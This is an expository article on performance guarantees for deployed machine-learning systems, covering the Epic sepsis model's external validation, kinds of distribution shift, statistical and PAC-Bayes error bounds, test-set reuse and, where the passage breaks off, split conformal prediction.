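# Performance guarantees and novelty detection for machine-learning systems in deployment

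## What a performance guarantee says and what deployment changes

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so its code alone does not show how well it will handle new cases. Developers estimate this by testing the system on labelled cases kept out of training, and a hospital or regulator then uses the estimate to decide whether to allow the system to run. A performance guarantee builds on the estimate by setting a limit on how badly the system will perform and stating the conditions under which that limit holds. After release, novelty detection methods run alongside the system and flag inputs of a kind absent from its training data.

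Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis performed worse in an external evaluation than the company had reported. Sepsis is the organ failure that can follow when the body overreacts to an infection. Epic, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals use, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed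 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to differing definitions and did not accuse Epic of a faulty calculation. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after the clinician had acted. The patients also differed. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Other hospitals' checks of the same model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

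Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients, though more than 100 organisations were still running the first version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. False alerts remain a burden, since at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Local tuning may explain why Epic's reported performance held up better for the second version than for the first, but all four systems had tuned the model, so the study cannot show whether tuning made the difference.

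Drops as large as Michigan's are not typical. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), a systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed a comparison of performance on internal and external data. Performance fell by an average of 6% on external data, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a classifier screens medical scans for one disease. It made 40 errors on 2,000 held-out cases (labelled scans that its developers kept out of training), an error rate of 2%. A prospective guarantee, one made before deployment, might be: "For twelve months or until a scanner changes, the error rate on adult scans from the two hospitals that supplied the test cases is at most 3%, with 95% confidence, provided that the test scans are a random sample of those to come." Each clause specifies something different, and leaving one out makes it hard to hold anybody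 to the guarantee.

The first part of a guarantee is the quantity it covers, which here is the risk, meaning the expected loss on a stated distribution of inputs. It is written R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is a scan, f(X) the classifier's answer, Y the correct answer and ℓ the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate. Details in the definition of Y can change measured performance considerably. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model on one set of 198,494 encounters and scored it against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A good AUC also doesn't determine how a model performs at a given alert threshold. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, the score threshold that caught 60%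 of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another.

The population is the set of cases the statement covers. When engineers specify it as a description of permitted operating conditions, they call it an operational design domain. The confidence level describes the procedure that produced the bound. If the developers repeatedly drew fresh sets of 2,000 scans and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of those bounds would lie at or above the true error rate. This does not mean that any particular scan has a 95% chance of being read correctly. The period matters because hospitals replace equipment and patients change, and without an end date people may keep relying on a bound after the conditions it was based on have changed.

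The usual assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each scan is drawn separately from the same distribution. Many methods need only the weaker condition of exchangeability, which requires that the order of the cases carry no information. Formally, the joint probability of the sequence Z₁, …, Zₙ, where each Z is a scan with its correct answer, stays the same under every reordering. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable, but the converse is false. For example, scans drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what remains. Exchangeability is enough for arguments about rank. If a new scan is exchangeable with the 2,000 held-out ones and all 2,001 are scored without ties, the new scan has a chance of exactly 1 in 2,001 of scoring highest.

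Hospital data violate both conditions in ordinary ways. Images of the same patient resemble each other, so 2,000 images from 500 patients carry less information than one image each from 2,000 patients. If a hospital replaces a scanner in June, scans from before and after can differ, so the order of the year's scans carries information. Developers can also spoil the test by reusing the held-out set over successive rounds of revision, which leaks information from it into training, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

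### Averages, single predictions and regions

The hypothetical classifier's 2% error rate is an average, which can hide large differences between scanners. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 test scans came from the main scanner and 100 from an old portable unit, and the classifier made 20 errors on each set. Its error rate is then 1.1% on the main scanner and 20% on the portable unit. If the portable unit later produces half the scans, the overall error rate rises to 10.5%, even though the classifier is unchanged and as accurate on each machine's scans as before.

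*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) distinguishes mixture-marginal validity, which holds on average over a given mix of configurations, from configuration-conditional validity, which holds in every configuration separately and therefore under any mix. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant components, provides both kinds of guarantee, with one for each situation that engineers can inspect and an aggregate figure under an assumed operating profile. The separate guarantees need enough data from each situation, so with only 100 portable scans, any bound for that unit will be loose.

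Some methods attach a claim to a single prediction. Conformal prediction, for example, gives a set of possible answers for each scan together with its coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct one. Although the set is for one patient's scan, this probability is ordinarily an average over all the scans that might have come up.

Other guarantees cover every input in a region. One might state, for example, that no brightening of a particular scan by up to 5% will change the classifier's answer. Such a guarantee rests on a proof rather than a sample, so it has no confidence level. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes these worst-case guarantees as strong but generally hard to obtain, because the tools scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. It considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems. A proof that the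 answer stays the same across a region also doesn't show that the answer is correct.

### How deployment departs from the test

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data developers used to train or test a system and that of the data it receives in use. The joint distribution of scans X and correct answers Y factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

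Under covariate shift, P(X) changes, making some inputs more common and others rarer, while P(Y|X), the correct answer for a given input, stays the same. A common example is a new scanner. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast-cancer model's threshold on mammograms from one manufacturer's machine, then applied it to mammograms from three other machines. The model still ranked images well on all of them, but the fixed threshold no longer gave the intended balance between missed cancers and false positives. On the worst-affected machine, sensitivity plus specificity minus one (1 is perfect, 0 is useless) was 0.30. Realigning the scores, without using any diagnoses, raised it to 0.65. A scanner change is covariate shift only if identical images still have the same correct diagnosis.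 Castro and colleagues prefer to call it acquisition shift, a change in how images are produced from anatomy, and distinguish it from a change in the patient population.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed, so the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. Suppose 200 of the invented classifier's 2,000 test scans showed disease, and it missed 20 of those and wrongly flagged 20 of the 1,800 healthy ones. In a clinic where 30% of patients are ill, the same miss and false-positive rates give an error rate of 3.8%, above the guaranteed 3%. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, the error rate falls to 1.2%, so the guarantee still holds, but only 45% of flagged patients have the disease, compared with 90% in the test.

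Concept shift changes P(Y|X), so the same input can have a different correct answer. Castro and colleagues give the example of a project whose health centres use slightly different grading scales, so the same image gets different labels at different centres. They see no clear remedy except to make assumptions about how the labels changed or to relabel the data, which is tedious.

A novel class is one that was not on the classifier's list of possible answers. When COVID-19 appeared in chest X-rays in 2020, a classifier limited to older diseases could not give the correct answer. Researchers classify this kind of change differently. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a new pandemic disease under covariate shift, because the patient population changes. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treat new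 classes as semantic shift and use covariate shift only for changes of appearance or domain.

After deployment, a hospital has the scans and the classifier's outputs, but mostly not the correct answers, which may take a biopsy or months of follow-up. Covariate shift is detectable in principle from the scans alone, since the inputs themselves change. Label shift is usually detectable too, though indirectly, because P(X) is an average of the classes' input distributions, weighted by how common each class is, and changes when those weights change.

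Which shifts a test detects depends largely on whether it examines the classifier's outputs or general image features. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. The output test was clearly better at detecting changes in prevalence. But in batches of 250 mammography exams, it caught only 25% of scanner shifts, while feature tests with trained encoders caught at least 80%. In chest X-rays, the output test caught fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women. A scanner change can also affect the outputs in the same way as a change in prevalence, and correcting for the wrong cause may do damage.

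Under pure concept shift, the correct answers change but the distribution of images stays the same, so no test on the images alone can detect it, and fresh labels are needed. A novel class, such as a new disease, can be detected from the images if it looks different in the features being compared. But three such patients among a thousand would barely change a batch statistic, which is why detectors for novel inputs score each scan individually.

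A detectable shift is not necessarily harmful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, which left every output practically unchanged. A monitor on the internal features raised an alarm in all six of these trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. Stable performance also does not reliably show that the inputs are unchanged. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) found that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect input changes.

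### Promising in advance and noticing in operation

The literature on detecting unfamiliar inputs uses several overlapping names, partly because the fields grew up separately, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out Of-Distribution Detection*. Yang and colleagues sort them by task. Anomaly detection looks for any departure from a predefined normal, in appearance or in class, and need not tell the normal cases apart. Novelty detection in the narrow sense looks for new classes and treats them more as material to learn from than as faults. Open-set recognition must detect new classes and also classify the known ones correctly. For classifiers, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is largely the same problem with different benchmarks, since researchers usually take the unfamiliar examples from another dataset instead of holding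 back some classes of the same one. Outlier detection has no separate training stage; it receives all the data at once and picks out the odd items. In most OOD work, the aim is to detect new classes, and the model is expected to cope with changes in appearance, but Yang and colleagues allow that rejecting anything that deviates from the training data can make sense in high-risk uses such as medical imaging. A scan reader needs to classify familiar scans and hold back novel ones, and "novelty detection" in the broad sense is a serviceable name for the second task.

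Neither a guarantee nor a detector is much use alone. The guarantee applies only to its stated population. Even in the mildest case, where only patient characteristics change, Castro and colleagues note that a predictor carries over but with no assurance about kinds of variation missing from the training data. A detector can flag every unfamiliar scan while the classifier misreads half of the familiar ones.

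In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers used historical data to set an AI reader's initial thresholds at two breast-screening services. After about two weeks of live use, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above target. The team reset the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 before and after deployment, so the advance estimate of how well the system ranks images remained accurate. The thresholds chosen in advance had to be corrected, and the team could detect this problem by counting recalls, which requires no confirmed diagnoses.

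The invented classifier illustrates this dependence. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scans show a disease outside its list, so that all its answers on them are wrong, while its error rate on the other 950 stays at 2%. It then makes 19 errors on familiar scans and 50 on novel ones, for an overall error rate of 6.9%. If a detector sends 40 of the 50 novel scans to a radiologist and, for simplicity, never stops a familiar one, the classifier answers 960 scans and gets 29 wrong, or 3.0%. The developers could measure the 2% error rate in the advance test before release, but they could not measure how many novel scans the detector would catch, because those scans show a disease they had never seen.

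## Bounding the failure rate before release

The invented classifier made 40 errors on 2,000 held-out scans, a rate of 2%, and its developers promised a rate of at most 3%. The extra percentage point allows for chance, since another 2,000 scans might have produced 30 errors or 50. This allowance is easy to calculate when the test scans are fresh and the failure is fairly common, much harder when developers have reused the scans, and close to hopeless when the failure is very rare.

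### Bounds from a held-out test set

The simplest bound comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the true risk by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance equal to δ, the probability of a wrong guarantee that the developers will accept, and solving for t gives

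R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the true risk and R̂ is the average loss on the test set. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With R̂ = 0.02 and n = 2,000, the square root comes to 0.027, so the error rate is at most about 4.7%. This is not enough to support the promised 3%. To shrink the allowance to one percentage point, the developers would need about 15,000 scans.

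Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it has to cover every loss between 0 and 1, including one that varies as much as a coin toss. A classifier that errs 2% of the time varies far less. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, describe an often tighter alternative, which takes the largest R satisfying

R̂ ln(R̂/R) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − R)) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

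For the invented classifier this gives 2.9%.

If the loss is simply right or wrong, the developers can do without inequalities. The number of errors in n independent cases follows a binomial distribution, so they can look for the largest error rate p at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ.

This is the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. For 40 errors in 2,000, it gives about 2.6%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) note in *Bound to Disagree* that no bound on an error count can be tighter, because this one computes the worst case exactly. If the true error rate were 3%, the developers would expect 60 errors and would see 40 or fewer only about four times in a thousand, so the test supports their promise with more than 99% confidence.

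The bound is much weaker for small groups of scans. For the old portable unit, 20 errors on 100 scans give a 95% upper bound of about 28% on the error rate. For the main scanner, 20 errors on 1,900 scans give a bound of about 1.5%.

### Reusing the test set

These calculations hold only if the developers chose the classifier without looking at the test scans. Suppose they tested 20 versions and kept the best, which made 40 errors. That version may have done best partly by luck. The usual correction, called a union bound, divides the 5% allowance equally among the 20 versions, so each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence. This raises the exact binomial bound from 2.6% to just over the promised limit of 3%.

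The correction requires relatively few extra test cases if the developers fix all the versions in advance. According to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), a test set of ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²) cases is enough to estimate the losses of T models to within ε. To estimate losses to within one percentage point, one model needs about 18,400 scans and 100 models need about 41,500. The formula no longer applies once developers look at each result before building the next version, because the later versions then depend on the test scans. Collecting a fresh test set for every version would restore the guarantee, but 100 versions would need about 4.1 million scans in all.

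Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and exceeded a threshold in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases. Hoeffding's formula would have allowed an error of only 1.2 percentage points.

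Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. If a model's training and held-out results are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the algorithm releases the held-out result with random noise added. Because each answer reveals so little about the held-out data, the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as not too many of them uncover overfitting. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% in the coin-toss experiment, but the team used looser settings there than their proof requires, so the formal guarantee does not cover that result.

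Reusing a test set seems to do less harm in practice than the worst case suggests. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains that the estimation error on n test examples can grow as √(k/n) when an analyst chooses k models adaptively, compared with √(log k / n) when the models are fixed in advance. Yet researchers have published hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and the best models still did well on newly collected images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes similar findings for two smaller benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Accuracy generally fell on the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, but newer models kept their lead over older ones even though their designers had more time to adapt to the old test set.

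This is reassuring about public benchmarks, but it doesn't give a hospital a number to use in a guarantee, and a team tuning against 2,000 scans can overfit to them much more easily than one tuning against 50,000 images. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets. After each round of evaluation, developers can turn the used test set into a validation set, which they may consult freely, and test the next claim on a fresh one.

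### Failures too rare to count

Suppose the invented classifier never overlooked a very large tumour in its 2,000 test scans. The true rate of this failure, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it approximates the exact binomial bound when no failures are observed. For 2,000 scans, the upper bound is 0.15%, or about one failure in 670 scans.

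To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the developers need about three million trials without a failure. At 1,000 scans a day, that would take more than eight years. If a single failure occurred, they would need about 4.7 million trials in total. Rare behaviour in language models poses the same difficulty, which is one reason researchers try to forecast such behaviour.

Long before modern machine learning, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot show that life-critical software fails as rarely as it must. A common target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

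Butler and Finelli also rejected redundancy as a way around this problem. Suppose two separately built scan readers each miss one large tumour in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same tumour only once in a million, and the developers could support each reader's figure with about 3,000 failure-free trials on scans of large tumours. But the two readers may well fail on the same difficult scans. To confirm the joint rate directly, the developers would again need three million trials.

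Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior, a distribution expressing belief before the test, and updates it on the results. If the prior treats every failure probability as equally likely, the chance of surviving m more trials after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This is one half when m is n + 1, so a long record without failures gives roughly even odds of another equally long one. Those odds are far too low to support a claim about a much longer period.

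Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. American driving resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Testing for more common outcomes takes fewer miles. For reported injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

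One reply is that developers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao and colleagues proposed combining road tests with earlier evidence about a car's design, while making the most pessimistic assumptions that the evidence allows. As a simplified example, suppose the design evidence justifies 90% confidence that the invented classifier can never overlook a large tumour. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability is assigned to a failure rate just above one in a million. The developers would then need about 750,000 failure-free trials, instead of three million, to reduce that probability to 5%. They would need about 2.9 million if their prior confidence were only 50%, and none if it were 95%, in which case the whole claim would rest on the design evidence. The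 method therefore replaces much of the testing with the work of justifying the prior, and a very strong prior is hard to check because of the same lack of data.

Simulation can also reduce the number of trials needed, by making dangerous situations common. Suppose the classifier overlooks large tumours only on scans where an implant hides part of the lung, and that these make up one scan in 10,000. To keep the overall failure rate below one in a million, it must fail on fewer than 1% of such scans. Testing it on 299 simulated ones without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. More generally, engineers can sample hard cases more often than they occur and weight each result by its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency. Feng, Sun and colleagues used a learned version of this idea for self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*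 (2023), and reported that it made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

In the example, the 299 scans can replace three million only if the simulated implants look real, the frequency of one in 10,000 is right, and no other kind of scan causes the failure. The last condition is the hardest to defend, because the failures that worry engineers most are often ones nobody thought to simulate.

### Bounds from the training data

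Scans kept for testing cannot be used to train the classifier, so learning theorists have looked for bounds that developers can compute from the training data. Training error alone underestimates the true risk because a large network can memorise its examples, so these bounds add a penalty for how flexibly the network can fit them. They come from PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", because the true risk is, with high probability, close to what the data indicate.

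Older penalties grow with the number of parameters or the size of the weights. For modern networks they usually give vacuous bounds, meaning bounds no better than random guessing and often above 100%. PAC-Bayes bounds have done better. Bazinet and colleagues state a standard one, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + λ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

In this formula, h is a model, R(h) is its true risk, and R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training cases, which must be independent draws from one distribution. P, the prior, is a set of weights over possible models that the developers fix before seeing the data. Q is the weighting they choose after training, and E_Q is an average over models drawn from Q. λ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, which is 1 for an error rate. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average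 over Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It measures how far Q has moved from P, and the penalty grows with it.

If the developers settle on a single model h from a countable list, KL(Q‖P) becomes ln(1/P(h)). In this case the bound has a simpler form, which Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used as their starting point:

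R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + λ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If P gives all its weight to one model h, chosen before anyone looked at the data, then ln(1/P(h)) is zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's. The additional term accounts for using the data to choose the model.

Compressing a model reduces the penalty ln(1/P(h)). A prior can favour models with short descriptions by giving a model that takes C bits to write down a weight of roughly 2⁻ᶜ. The penalty is then at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. There are few short descriptions, so one is very unlikely to fit a large dataset by luck, whereas long descriptions are so numerous that some will fit almost any dataset.

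Suppose the invented classifier had 100,000 training scans and a training error of 1%. If its ten million weights take 16 bits each, the penalty exceeds 2,300 percentage points and the bound is useless. If the developers can describe everything it learned in 1,000 bits, the penalty falls to 6 points and the bound is 7%. At 100 bits, the penalty is 2 points. But compression usually raises the training error, so the tightest bound comes from balancing training error against description length.

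### What the bounds certify for large models

This approach has produced non-vacuous bounds for language models, even though they can have billions of parameters. The first such bounds covered only heavily compressed versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and these versions wrote ungrammatical text. Those bounds counted each training document as one data point. Lotfi and colleagues instead counted each token, the word or word fragment that a model predicts next. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the team used an inequality for sequences that does not require independence. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they could obtain bounds for much larger models.

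The bound was applied to versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models stored at about two bits per weight. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, predicts the next token wrongly at most 47.5% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter model the bound was 58.3%, because the extra bits needed to describe the larger model outweighed its better fit. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The bound covers only newly sampled next tokens for contexts that appeared in the data, so it does not directly limit the error rate on new text. It also doesn't measure how often the model's answers are true.

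Later bounds on next-token prediction are not always tighter. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a model uses. With a calibration sample of 200,000, its bound on prediction loss for the smallest GPT-2 model is 14.84 bits, barely below the 15.62 bits of random guessing. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. With a sample of 32,000, the GPT-2 bound is vacuous.

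A guarantee for a compressed model may not hold for the original. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) avoided compression by dividing the space of possible inputs into 200 regions and counting the training images in each. For 30 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, their bounds on the error rate ranged from 30% to 56%, while the test error rates ranged from 12% to 30%. The tightest bounds came from regions drawn using held-out images.

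The penalty in Than and Phan's computable bound depends on the regions and the images but not on the network, so the network with the lower training error always gets the lower bound, even if its test error is higher. With the simplest regions, one network has a test error of 20.3% and a bound of 40.1%, while another has a test error of 11.8% and a bound of 42.2%. Bazinet and colleagues tried the method on the much smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and obtained bounds of 87% and 91%, close to the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten classes. This is compatible with Than and Phan's results, since they acknowledge that their bound is weak when data are scarce.

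Bazinet and colleagues used a different method to bound the error of the unmodified network. They bounded the error of a simpler stand-in model, then added a bound on how often the two models disagree. Counting disagreements requires fresh inputs but no labels. On CIFAR-10 their best bound was 17.4% for a network with a test error of 5.8%, and on MNIST it was 1.8% for a network with a test error of 0.5%. Both bounds came from a stand-in trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, so they still relied on a held-out test.

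The same idea is useful for software updates. Suppose the developers replace the invented classifier with a faster version, and the two disagree on 100 of 10,000 new, unlabelled scans. The exact binomial bound puts the true disagreement rate below about 1.2%. Adding the old classifier's 2.6% gives a bound of 3.8% on the new version's failure rate. This bound holds with 90% confidence because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

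A prompt, the instruction a user gives to a language model, can have a very short description. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for prompts that made Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording after a brief description of the task. The best bound on the error rate, at 90% confidence, was 46.8% for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt, tuned only for accuracy, had a lower training error but a bound of 95%, even after an adjustment for sample size. They concede that 46.8% may be too high to be useful. The shorter prompt's error on its 160 training examples was 13.1%. If it had shown the same error on 160 held-out examples, Hoeffding's formula would have given a bound of about 22%.

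Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived bounds for a form of training in which a model earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. They first trained a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B without limiting its description length, then trained a second version to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers. This works because the bound's penalty depends only on the length of the final model's description, not on how the developers found it. The second version kept 84% to 97% of the first one's accuracy, and its changes to the original model were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the first one's.

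The result is a lower limit on accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In all four, the limit was 9% to 51% above the model's accuracy before training and within 6% to 11% of the compact version's accuracy. The limit therefore supports the claim that training improved accuracy on new problems of the same kind. The smallest of the four training sets had more than 400,000 problems.

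Lamb and colleagues certified error rates for language-model judges, which label another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing judges to four datasets by training only a small add-on. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, sharing a single scaling factor across all layers cut the add-on's raw size from 576 bits to 80. With 300,567 examples, the certified upper bounds on the error rate were 17% to 23%, close to the measured 16% to 21%. With 792 examples, the bounds were 36% to 40%, around twice the measured rates or more. Standard add-ons took up to 28 million bits and gave vacuous bounds in every case.

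The compact judges used to obtain these certificates were less accurate than the standard ones. On the largest dataset, their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. A developer who insisted on a bound from training data would therefore deploy a less accurate judge, even though a held-out test could certify the better one.

### When a training-data bound is worth having

A fresh test set of even modest size usually gives the tighter bound. Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches by holding out different shares of each dataset. On the two smallest datasets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, the held-out bound became tighter when they set aside about 10%, or roughly 80 and 130 examples. On a dataset of 28,984 examples, holding out about 1% was enough. On the largest dataset, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

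The training-data bound is thus most useful when labels are so scarce that holding out even a hundred would harm the model. It also helps when developers want to compare many versions. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all the models under its prior at once, so developers can choose one after seeing the results, and recording a choice among 1,000 configurations adds only 10 bits to the model's description. Developers do not have this freedom with a held-out set once its results begin to guide the design. The bound can also help to explain why a model generalises, which a test score alone cannot do. Aviation regulators have begun to ask for generalisation bounds.

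Developers can choose any prior that does not depend on the certification examples. For an adapted language model, the prior includes the original model. If that model was trained on those examples, the short description of the add-on does not account for everything learned from them, and the bound does not hold. Developers may find this overlap hard to rule out when the datasets are public.

Both kinds of bound also assume that the cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample. The invented classifier's 2.6% bound does not cover a clinic with 30% of patients ill, because its error rate there would be 3.8%. Lamb and colleagues say that developers must recompute a judge's certificate if they change the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of user requests. A larger sample from the old distribution would not help, because it would only make the bound more precise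 for the old population.

Labelled cases from the new population help. Zhu and colleagues show that if developers fixed the model without using these cases, the compression penalty disappears, leaving only a Hoeffding term. The clinic could therefore compute a new bound from 2,000 newly labelled scans of its own, whatever data the classifier was trained on.

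## Attaching a guarantee to each prediction

The bounds in the previous section limit how often a classifier errs over many scans. A radiologist looking at one scan may want to know which diagnoses remain plausible for that patient. Conformal prediction lists them in a set that contains the true diagnosis at a guaranteed average rate, called its coverage. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model and needs only a calibration set of held-out labelled cases.

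The invented classifier answers only "disease" or "healthy", so suppose its developers build a version that chooses among five diagnoses. They reserve 999 labelled scans for calibration and want the prediction sets to contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time.

### Split conformal prediction

The developers first choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when diagnosis y fits scan x badly. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) begins with a score of one minus the probability that the model assigns to the diagnosis. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7, the score for pneumonia is 0.3.

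The developers then compute the score of the correct diagnosis for each of the n calibration scans and sort the results. The threshold q̂ is the kth smallest score, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scans and α = 0.1, k is 900. For a new scan, the classifier outputs every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold:

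C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A clear scan with probabilities of 0.93, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gets one diagnosis, and an ambiguous scan with 0.48, 0.31, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.02 gets three.

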